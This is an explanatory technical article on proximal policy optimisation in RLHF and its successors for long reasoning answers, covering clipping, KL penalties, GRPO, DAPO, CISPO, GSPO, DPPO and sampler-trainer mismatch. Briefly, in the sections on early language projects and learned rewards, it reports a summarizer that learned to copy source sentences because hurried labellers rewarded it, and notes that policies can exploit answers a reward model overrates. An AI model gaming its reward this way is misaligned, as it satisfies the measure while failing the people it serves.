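# PPO in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its limits in training reasoning models

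## How language models are trained on human preferences with PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and first applied to simulated robots and video games. From 2019 the company also used it to train language models on human preferences, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and a separate network learns to predict their choices. PPO then adjusts the language model so that its answers get high scores from that network. Since early 2025, much reinforcement learning work has gone into reasoning models, which generate a long chain of thought before the final answer. Several parts of PPO work poorly on texts of that length.

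### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and eventually receives a reward. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) applies these terms to text generation. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens (words or fragments of words) generated so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over the next token. The reward is a single number given when the answer is finished, and zero at every earlier step.

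In ordinary text generation, the next state is the old one with the chosen token added, so the only randomness comes from the model's sampling. For agents that run commands, the state also includes the output of those commands.

Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that many implementations treat the entire answer as one action instead of treating each token as a separate action. For the simplest training rule, the choice makes no difference, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It matters when a method gives some tokens more credit than others.

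### The policy gradient

PPO belongs to the policy gradient methods, which estimate how a small change in the model's parameters would change the expected reward, and then take a step in the direction that raises it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

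Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to token $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Its gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes this token more likely. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the token was than expected. The update makes the token more likely in that state if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The gradient estimate averages these contributions over all $N$ tokens in a batch of samples. In the crudest version, every token in the answer gets the final reward as its advantage.

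PPO differentiates the model's probabilities but not the reward, so the reward can be something non-differentiable, such as a human judgment or whether a program passes a test.

Brunskill (2026), in *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course, describes the basic policy-gradient estimate as "unbiased but very noisy", meaning that it is correct on average but varies widely between samples. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward. Suppose a model picks between two tokens with equal probability, token A earns a reward of 10 and token B earns 11, and one parameter, the log-odds of B, controls the choice. Each sample of B pushes the parameter up by 5.5, and each sample of A pushes it down by 5. The average push is 0.25 upwards, which is correct, but half the samples push the wrong way and every push is at least twenty times too large. With a baseline of 10.5, the rewards become −0.5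 for A and +0.5 for B, so a sample of either token pushes the parameter up by exactly 0.25, with no noise.

The average stays the same for any baseline that depends on the state but not on the chosen token. Probabilities over the next token always sum to one, so whatever makes some tokens likelier makes others less likely, and the pushes cancel when weighted by probability:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

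A natural baseline is the policy's expected reward from the current state. Its exact value is unknown, and much of the disagreement over PPO for reasoning models is about how to estimate it.

The formula also assumes that the samples come from the current policy, which makes the training on-policy. After one gradient step the policy has changed, so the old samples, strictly speaking, came from a different model. Discarding them after every step would be wasteful, because generating text takes a lot of compute. But Schulman and colleagues warn that taking many steps on the same samples with the plain objective often leads to "destructively large policy updates". PPO uses clipping to make some reuse safe. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value at sampling time.

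### One training step and its four networks

InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, is the best-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it with four networks, two of which change during reinforcement learning.

| Network | Output | Starting point in InstructGPT | During PPO |
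|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Probabilities for the next token | GPT-3 after supervised training on human demonstrations | Trained |
| Reference model | The same, as a fixed comparison | The policy before reinforcement learning | Frozen |
| Reward model | One score for a finished answer | A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3, trained on human rankings | Frozen |
| Critic | Expected reward from each partial answer | The reward model | Trained |

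Ouyang and colleagues first trained a reward model on labellers' rankings of four to nine answers to each prompt. They fitted the model's scores so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the log-odds that a labeller prefers the first answer to the second.

A PPO step then begins with 512 rollouts. The policy samples an answer of up to about 1,000 tokens to each prompt, and the reward model gives each finished answer a single score. The reference model processes the same text to compute the probability that the policy would have given each token before PPO training. Wherever the two models' probabilities differ, a small KL penalty changes the reward at that token, which discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model. Intermediate rewards are therefore not quite zero, and the reward model's score is added at the last token. The critic predicts at every token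 how much reward is still to come. Comparing those predictions with the rewards that followed gives each token its advantage.

Ouyang and colleagues then split the 512 answers at random into eight smaller batches and went through them once. On each batch, they updated the policy with the clipped objective and the critic to reduce its prediction errors. From the second batch on, the data were slightly off-policy, because the policy had changed since it generated the answers. The next step started with new answers. The full run used 256,000 answers, or about 500 steps, over about 31,000 distinct prompts, so each prompt was used about eight times on average.

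### From robots to InstructGPT

Schulman and colleagues designed PPO without language in mind. They tested it on simulated robots, where it beat earlier methods on almost all tasks, and on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 of the games when scored by average reward over the whole of training, but only 19 when scored by the last 100 episodes, against 28 for ACER, a more complicated method. PPO was appealing more for its fast learning and simple code than for its final scores. When OpenAI released PPO, it wrote that the algorithm had already become its default because of "its ease of use and good performance". This was before RLHF was applied to language models.

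*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied PPO to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. One task was to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. With only 5,000 human comparisons for training, PPO produced a model that labellers preferred to the original 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. Summarising went less well, because even after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and did so 98 per cent of the time on news articles. Labellers still preferred its summaries of those articles to human-written ones 84 per cent of the time. PPO had optimised what the labels measured, but Ziegler and colleagues took the result as a bad sign, because copying is easy to check and hurried labellers had probably rewarded it.

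In the follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues put more effort into the labels. They trained their labellers closely and gathered about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They also gave the critic a separate network from the policy. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate references. Part of the gain came from longer summaries, but a 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65 per cent of comparisons after correcting for length. That version needed roughly 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning to produce summaries of fewer than 48 tokens.

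InstructGPT extended the recipe from one task to the full range of prompts customers typed into OpenAI's interface. Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on demonstrations, then built the reward model, then ran PPO. Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and at equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. PPO accounted for only part of this improvement. Prompting GPT-3 with examples already helped, supervised training on demonstrations helped more, and PPO added a further gain. Lambert writes that when ChatGPT appeared, it was widely understood that OpenAI had used a variant of PPO, and that many early projects elsewhere built on that.

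### Learned and verifiable rewards

In all three language projects, the reward came from a network that only roughly imitates human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data was not used in training about 70 per cent of the time. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, which left little room for improvement. Strong optimisation can also lead the policy to produce answers that the reward model overrates, which is a main reason for the KL penalty.

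Reasoning models mostly train on a verifiable reward instead, which a program computes by checking the answer. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, for example, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model only when its final answer to a maths problem was correct. This method needs no reward model and does not depend on anyone's preferences. However, it works only for problems whose answers can be checked, and a right-or-wrong reward does not show which part of the reasoning was wrong.

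Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, dates the current era of reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. By his figures, reinforcement learning took about 5 per cent as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, a model from October 2026. An inefficient reinforcement learning algorithm would therefore add little to the total compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, but a great deal to that used for Beam.

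The answers have grown too.

| Training run | Task | Longest text, in tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Continuing fiction | 24 | Learned |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Summaries | 48 | Learned |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Following instructions | About 1,000 | Learned |
| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | Maths | 4,096 | Verifiable |
| Qi and colleagues, 2026 | Maths | 24,000 | Verifiable |
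| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | Agents working in a terminal | 65,536, over up to 64 turns | Verifiable |

In 2019, PPO had to distribute credit for a single reward over 24 tokens, but in the longest maths answers of Qi and colleagues it has to do so over a thousand times as many. A failed proof of that length may contain one wrong step and thousands of correct tokens, and an update that doesn't distinguish between them will make all of them less likely.

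### Two meanings of "PPO"

Arguments about whether PPO suits such tasks often go wrong because the name has two meanings. Schulman and colleagues defined the clipped objective for any estimate of the advantage. Their complete algorithm, titled "PPO, Actor-Critic Style", treats the policy as the actor and usually gets the advantages from a critic. Later authors use either meaning. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) defines PPO by the clipped objective and mentions the critic as an addition made in practice. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) introduces PPO as an actor-critic method.

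Whether group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, counts as PPO depends on whether "PPO" means the full algorithm with its critic or only the clipped objective. GRPO needs no critic because it samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. But it clips probability ratios exactly as PPO does, according to *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026), and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes it as a PPO variant. It is therefore safer to say that DeepSeek-R1 dropped PPO's critic but kept its clipped objective than to say that it dropped PPO.

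PPO with a critic was the default for early preference training, and the first RLHF pipelines relied predominantly on it. Open work on reasoning models largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, as Wei and colleagues recount, though most of it kept PPO's clipped objective. In 2026 critics are coming back, especially for long agent tasks, while newer rules compete with clipping. PPO is therefore no longer an undisputed default, whether the term means the method with a critic or only the clipped objective.

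## The clipped update and its trouble with long answers

### From trust regions to clipping

After the first gradient step on a batch, the answers are slightly off-policy, so PPO weights each token by its probability ratio:

$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the batch. A token counts double if the current policy is twice as likely to choose it as the old policy was, a reweighting called importance sampling. The average of $r_t \hat{A}_t$ over the batch is the surrogate objective, which stands in for the expected reward. Before the first update on the batch, every ratio is 1 and the gradient of the surrogate equals the policy gradient.

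The surrogate becomes unreliable as the new policy moves away from the old one. The ratio corrects for the choice of each token but not for the text before it, which the new policy would also write differently. The advantages are also out of date, because they measure how good the tokens were under the old policy. Yet for a token with a positive advantage, the surrogate rises linearly with the ratio, so an optimiser can keep increasing it by making that token more likely.

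Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a method from 2015, deals with this by capping how far the policy may move in one round. It maximises the surrogate subject to

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right] \le \delta$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, and it is zero when they are identical. TRPO measures this divergence from the policy that generated the current batch, not from the frozen reference model used in RLHF. Solving the constrained problem requires information about the curvature of the constraint, which makes TRPO complicated and hard to scale to large models.

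Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the theory behind TRPO to text generation. They prove that

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \ge L'_\mu(\pi) - 2\xi T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

$J$ is the expected reward, $\mu$ the sampling policy, $L'_\mu$ the improvement the surrogate predicts, $\xi$ the largest possible reward and $T$ the maximum length in tokens. Total variation is the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others, and $D_{\max}$ is its largest value at any position. If rewards are at most 1, keeping the last term below 0.1 allows about 0.5 per cent of the probability to move at each position in a 48-token summary, but only about 0.001 per cent in a 24,000-token answer.

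The permitted change shrinks in proportion to the answer's length. A second bound in the same paper uses the sum of the changes along the answer, so it allows larger changes when only a few tokens change much. The limits used in practice are thousands of times looser than the first bound would allow for such long answers, so the theory supports having a limit but not any particular value.

### The clipped objective, case by case

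PPO replaces TRPO's constraint with a change to the objective itself:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\big(r_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right]$$

The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged if it is between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest limit. A common value of $\epsilon$ is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

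| Advantage | Ratio | Term that the minimum selects | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above $1+\epsilon$ | $(1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_t$, a constant | None: the gradient is zero |
| Positive | $1+\epsilon$ or lower | $r_t\hat{A}_t$ | More likely |
| Negative | Below $1-\epsilon$ | $(1-\epsilon)\hat{A}_t$, a constant | None: the gradient is zero |
| Negative | $1-\epsilon$ or higher | $r_t\hat{A}_t$ | Less likely |

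The gradient vanishes only when a token has already passed the limit in the direction its advantage favours. Suppose a token has a positive advantage, but updates on other tokens have halved its probability. Its ratio of 0.5 is outside the range, but PPO still makes it more likely.

Clipping does not set a hard bound on how far a token's probability ratio can move. A clipped token contributes zero gradient, so it does nothing to bring its ratio back into the clipping range. Updates on other tokens can push the ratio further out, because all tokens share the same parameters.

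Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without any limit, the surrogate scored −0.39, because the policy did far worse than random on one task. Clipping scored 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. The best alternative, a penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy, scored 0.74. These policies were small networks controlling a few joints, whereas a language model chooses among roughly 150,000 tokens.

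Weights inside the clipping range also cause problems. Among tokens with positive advantages, those whose probability has already risen get larger weights than those whose probability has lagged. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) describes this as a self-reinforcing loop. For tokens with negative advantages, the weight has no upper limit, so a single token with a very high ratio can dominate an update. The open-source training library verl therefore drops such tokens by default once their ratio exceeds 3.

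### Why clipping holds back rare tokens

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token at probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before its gradient vanishes, while a token at 0.8 can rise to 0.96, a gain 800 times as large. For tokens that start above about 0.83, the upper limit never takes effect, because 1.2 times the old probability is more than 1.

Each new batch resets the starting point, so a rare token's probability can rise in stages. But at 20 per cent per round, it needs 35 rounds to get from 0.001 to 0.5. The policy must also sample the token again in each round, which at first happens once in a thousand tries.

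This matters for reasoning models because a change of direction can begin with an unlikely word. Suppose a model is halfway through a flawed proof and gives "Wait" a probability of 0.001. If sampling that word leads to a correct answer, its probability should rise a lot, but clipping stops the push once it has risen by a fifth, to 0.0012. Tokens that continue the flawed proof are often likely already, so clipping barely limits how much their probability can rise.

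*DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, attributes entropy collapse to the upper clipping limit. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In the team's first runs with PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly, and the policy gave nearly identical answers to some prompts. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

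Qi and colleagues looked at which tokens GRPO clips. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the 50 most frequently clipped tokens in good answers included "Wait", "Since" and "Instead", but also "the" and several digits. The counts are not adjusted for how common each token is, so the list is weak evidence.

In an experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the training reward rose substantially faster when the clipping limits were lifted only for tokens with a sampling probability below 0.1. Lifting both the upper and lower limits worked better than lifting either one alone. Lifting only the upper limit kept entropy high but didn't significantly speed up training. Lifting only the lower limit sped up early learning, but entropy later collapsed and performance dropped.

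Clipping stops training from suppressing bad rare tokens as well as from raising the probability of good ones. The usual explanation is therefore incomplete, because it covers only the good tokens. In this experiment, the failure to suppress bad tokens slowed early learning more.

### Clip-higher and CISPO

The simplest remedy is to raise the upper limit. *DAPO* calls this "clip-higher" and uses separate values for the two sides:

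$$\mathrm{clip}(r_t,\ 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}), \qquad \epsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2,\quad \epsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28$$

A token with a probability of 0.001 can now rise to 0.00128 in one round, and reaching 0.5 takes 26 rounds instead of 35. The team kept the lower limit unchanged because they feared that loosening it would push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

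Clip-higher kept entropy up and raised the score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 36 to 38 per cent. *DAPO*'s other changes, which concern sampling, averaging and overlong answers, account for most of the total rise from 30 to 50 per cent. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also found that clip-higher reduces entropy collapse, as does an entropy bonus that switches on when needed. The evidence that clip-higher preserves diversity is stronger than the evidence that it greatly improves accuracy.

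CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, keeps every token in the update. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced it because ordinary clipping discards a token's contribution entirely once the ratio passes the limit. CISPO caps the weight instead:

$$J^{\text{CISPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sg}\big(\mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,\hat{A}_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

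The symbol sg (stop-gradient) means that the optimiser treats the clipped ratio as a constant. The gradient then comes only from the log-probability, so clipping the ratio never reduces it to zero. *MiniMax-M1* reports lower variance and more stable training.

However, capping the weight does not limit how far a token's probability can move. As long as the advantage is positive, each further step makes the token more likely, no matter how much its probability has already risen. Qi and colleagues ran CISPO in large-scale tests with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. Performance collapsed completely in one run with a 30-billion-parameter model and deteriorated in another with an 8-billion-parameter model.

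*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) reports much better results with the same capped weight. But its experiments used only one gradient step per batch and limited answers to 512 or 1,024 tokens, so the policy had less opportunity to diverge.

### GSPO: one ratio for the whole answer

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object to token-level ratios altogether. They work on the Qwen models at Alibaba, and their method, GSPO, gives each answer a single ratio:

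$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log r_t\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $|y|$ is its length in tokens. GSPO replaces $r_t$ with $s$ in PPO's clipped objective, so it keeps or drops whole answers and gives every token in an answer the same weight.

They argue that importance sampling works by averaging over many samples, but each position in an answer supplies only one, so the token ratios add noise that builds up over long answers. They also think the correction should apply to the whole answer, because the reward does. Their objection is to noise rather than bias, since a ratio from a single sample is still right on average.

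GSPO is also an approximation. The exact weight for an answer would be the product of its token ratios, but a few tokens can change that product greatly, so GSPO uses the geometric mean of the ratios instead. Its clipping range is therefore narrow, from 0.9997 to 1.0004. This range still allows the probability of a longer answer to change more. At the upper limit, a 1,000-token answer can become about 1.5 times as likely as before, and a 10,000-token answer about 55 times.

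The case for GSPO is strongest for mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Zheng and colleagues found that after a single update to a 30-billion-parameter model, about 10 per cent of the experts chosen for the same text had changed. Token probabilities can then change sharply for reasons that have little to do with the advantage.

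GRPO did not converge properly on this model until the team recorded the router's choices during sampling and reused them in training, a technique called routing replay. GSPO converged without routing replay, because jumps at single tokens largely average out over an answer. With equal compute, GSPO also did better on mathematics and programming than GRPO did with routing replay.

GSPO clipped about a hundred times the fraction of tokens that GRPO did and still learned faster. Zheng and colleagues take this as further evidence that GRPO's token-level signal is noisy. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) notes that GSPO's shared ratio hides differences between tokens and that its narrow clipping limits may hold back useful updates. A long answer with one large, well-placed shift in token probability can contribute nothing to the update because of small shifts elsewhere.

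### DPPO: limiting the change in probability

Qi and colleagues keep a limit for each token but measure the policy change differently. The total variation between the old and new distributions at one position is half the average of $|r_t - 1|$ over all the tokens the old policy could have sampled. PPO checks $|r_t - 1|$ for only the sampled token, which is a noisy estimate of that average. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise links this noise to premature clipping and lost exploration.

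The estimate is also systematically misleading. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, though only about 1 per cent of the total probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19 per cent, but PPO does not clip it because the ratio is 0.808.

Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), multiplies each token's term $r_t\hat{A}_t$ by a mask:

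$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{A}_t > 0,\ r_t > 1 \text{ and } D_t > \delta \\ 0 & \text{if } \hat{A}_t < 0,\ r_t < 1 \text{ and } D_t > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the simplest version, $D_t$ is the change in the sampled token's probability, $|\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \mu(a_t \mid s_t)|$. This amounts to PPO's rule with $\epsilon$ divided by the token's sampling probability. It still uses only one token, but a version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

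| Method | Limit for a token at 0.001 | Limit for a token at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 0.0012 | 0.96 |
| *DAPO*, $\epsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28$ | 0.00128 | None |
| CISPO | None | None |
| GSPO | None for single tokens | None for single tokens |
| DPPO, $\delta = 0.15$ | 0.151 | 0.95 |

In five large-scale settings, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with clip-higher and reached better final results. On a mixture-of-experts model, DPPO without routing replay beat the other methods that used routing replay. DPPO also helped in preference training, so the bias against rare tokens is not confined to long reasoning. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of chat answers, a 4-billion-parameter model had a length-corrected win rate of 80.9 per cent after DPPO and 77.1 per cent after GRPO.

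DPPO's gains probably come more from freeing rare tokens than from restraining common ones. In four of the five large settings, the probability version used $\delta = 0.2$. If a token's probability falls by more than 0.2, its ratio must also drop below 0.8, so this threshold permits every fall that ordinary clipping permits, including the one from 0.99 to 0.80. A variant that measures the KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.05, blocks that fall.

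A further experiment shows which updates are most important to block. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a sound method should reach nearly full marks. Importance sampling without a limit collapsed. Blocking only the updates on bad answers where a token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5 was enough to stabilise it. These made up at most 0.5 per cent of updates. Ordinary clipping would block them too, so the result supports having a limit more than it supports DPPO's in particular.

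*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that DPPO still applies the same threshold at every position, even though a change early in an answer affects more of the text than a change near the end.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

In practice, the ratio reflects both how much the policy has changed since sampling and differences between two pieces of software. Laboratories generate answers with a fast inference engine, here called the sampler, and compute gradients with a separate trainer. The two should assign the same probabilities when they have the same weights, but they usually do not.

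Some of the difference between the sampler and the trainer comes from rounding. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2. The sampler produces one token at a time while the trainer processes whole answers in parallel, so they add numbers in different orders. Laboratories may also run the sampler at lower precision to save time, and in mixture-of-experts models the two engines can send the same token to different experts. In asynchronous training, the sampler also uses older weights than the trainer.

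These differences affect low-probability tokens most. Qi and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter model with identical weights in both engines and found that the ratios of low-probability tokens varied widely, while total variation stayed fairly stable. Rounding alone can push such a token outside PPO's clipping range before any learning.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) used as its baseline a system whose training and inference engines agree exactly. It found that small numerical disagreements between the engines were enough on their own to make training collapse. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary runs. Marek and Ryabinin cite one team that found 8-bit sampling stable with simple token-level weighting, and another, at Microsoft, whose runs diverged despite efforts to minimise the mismatch.

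Many open-source systems use the trainer to recompute the old probabilities and clip relative to those. All ratios then start at 1, but the answers still came from the sampler, so recomputing hides the mismatch without removing it. When Qi and colleagues switched a stable DPPO run to recomputed probabilities, the mismatch grew and the run collapsed. They recommend using the sampler's probabilities, which also cuts training compute by about a quarter.

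Switching both engines from the bf16 number format to the more precise fp16 greatly reduces the gap. Special routines can also narrow it by making the order of operations consistent, though they use the hardware less efficiently.

### Correcting for the mismatch

In principle, importance sampling corrects the mismatch exactly, but its weights are useless for long answers. The right weight for a whole answer is the product of $p/q$ over all its tokens, where $p$ is the trainer's probability for a token and $q$ is the sampler's. Suppose the ratios deviate from 1 by independent random errors of about 1 per cent. The product typically stays within 7 per cent of 1 over 48 tokens, but is off by a factor of nearly 5 over 24,000. With errors of 5 per cent, the factor over 24,000 tokens exceeds 2,000, and a handful of answers would determine the whole update.

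Most methods therefore weight each token separately. This avoids the product but no longer corrects for differences in the preceding text. Single ratios can still be very large for rare tokens, so the methods also bound them:

- Truncated importance sampling uses the weight $\min(p/q,\,C)$, with $C$ often set to 2. It has the same form as CISPO's weight, but here its purpose is to correct for the mismatch.
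- IcePop, from the Ling team, keeps the ratio as a weight when it lies between 0.5 and 5 and drops the token otherwise. Unlike PPO's clipping, this applies on both sides whatever the sign of the advantage. The full method also keeps PPO's clipping for changes between policy versions.

Both bounds reduce noise but introduce some bias, mainly affecting rare tokens. In the test with 1,460 solvable problems, training collapsed sooner with truncated weights than with untruncated ones.

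Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin introduced in September 2026, starts from a different diagnosis. Suppose the trainer gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, the sampler gives them 0.4 and 0.6, and both always earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Each sample of B still pushes the log-odds of B up by 0.5, and each sample of A pushes them down by 0.5. The average push is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1 upwards.

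The trainer thus drifts towards the sampler. At the next synchronisation the sampler copies the trainer's new weights but still has its own rounding error, so it may favour B again, which would continue the drift. Ordinary imitation of another model does not have this problem, because the imitated model does not change.

In general, write $s = \nabla_\theta \log p$ for the push from a sampled token and $\bar{s}$ for its average under the sampler. The expected update at one position, for a reward or advantage $R$, is then

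$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\bar{s}}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Only the covariance depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. Score centering removes the drift by subtracting $\bar{s}$ from every push. In the example, B's push becomes +0.4 and A's −0.6, and the two cancel on average. The correction does not depend on which token the sampler drew, so a rare token cannot make it extremely large, as it can a ratio.

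The exact correction requires the sampler's whole distribution at every position, which would take about 20 terabytes to store for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens. Storing only the 128 most likely tokens at each position worked equally well in every test, and training took at most 1 per cent longer.

Marek and Ryabinin compared the methods on a 30-billion-parameter model by running the sampler at progressively lower precision. With 8-bit sampling, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58 per cent accuracy on the training problems. When they stored the sampler's working memory in 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps and IcePop's masking collapsed later, while score centering reached 52 per cent and truncated importance sampling reached 51. At the harshest setting, score centering reached 30 per cent, truncated importance sampling 12 and every other method less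 than 5.

Score centering therefore has a clear advantage only when the mismatch is severe. The answers were short, and a mild mismatch might plausibly do similar damage over a long run, but this was not tested. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best combined with truncation or masking.

Follow-up work came quickly. *Sampler Replay* (2026) proves that full score centering is equivalent to computing the trainer's update from the sampler's output distribution. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) adds a penalty for moving away from the sampling policy, because centering alone does not limit that movement. In a December 2026 lecture, Lambert lists industry adopters, including the training service Tinker.

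### What GRPO inherits

The clipped objective itself causes the bias against rare tokens, so GRPO has it too, and most of the experiments that exposed the bias used GRPO. A critic does not remove it. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi and colleagues trained PPO with a critic on the same 1,460 problems, and the reward collapsed. When they replaced only the clipping rule with DPPO's, training stayed stable. Zheng and colleagues' objection to noisy token ratios applies to both PPO and GRPO.

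The mismatch between sampler and trainer destabilises training even without clipping, so it has a different origin. But clipping protects poorly against it. In Marek and Ryabinin's tests, the clipping rules from PPO and *DAPO* worked when the weights were outdated, which changes the ratios in the way clipping is designed to handle, but failed when the differences came from rounding.

A critic could in principle remove this drift. If it predicted the expected reward exactly at every position, subtracting its prediction would make the average advantage at each position zero. GRPO subtracts the same average at every position in an answer, so some drift remains wherever the text so far has made success more or less likely.

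## The KL penalty to a reference model

Clipping compares the policy only with the version that generated the current batch, so the policy can stay within the clipping range at every update and still end up far from the initial model.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the frozen reference model over many updates. The penalty grows as the differences between the two models accumulate.

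### The objective, token by token

With the penalty, the training objective for a prompt $x$ becomes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the reward for a whole answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence compares two distributions over all possible answers, which are far too many to list. But an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum over the tokens $a_t$, each chosen in its state $s_t$:

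$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\right]$$

The penalty at each token is therefore $\beta$ times one of these log-ratios. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token with probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference model receives a penalty of $0.1 \times \log 2$, or about 0.07. A token that is less probable under the policy than under the reference model receives a small bonus. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the penalties outweigh the bonuses unless the two models are identical.

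The KL penalty is summed over tokens, so it grows with the length of the answer. If the policy diverges from the reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token (a nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural), the total is 0.48 nats over a 48-token summary and 240 nats over a 24,000-token chain of thought. With $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty on the chain of thought is 4.8, nearly five times the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

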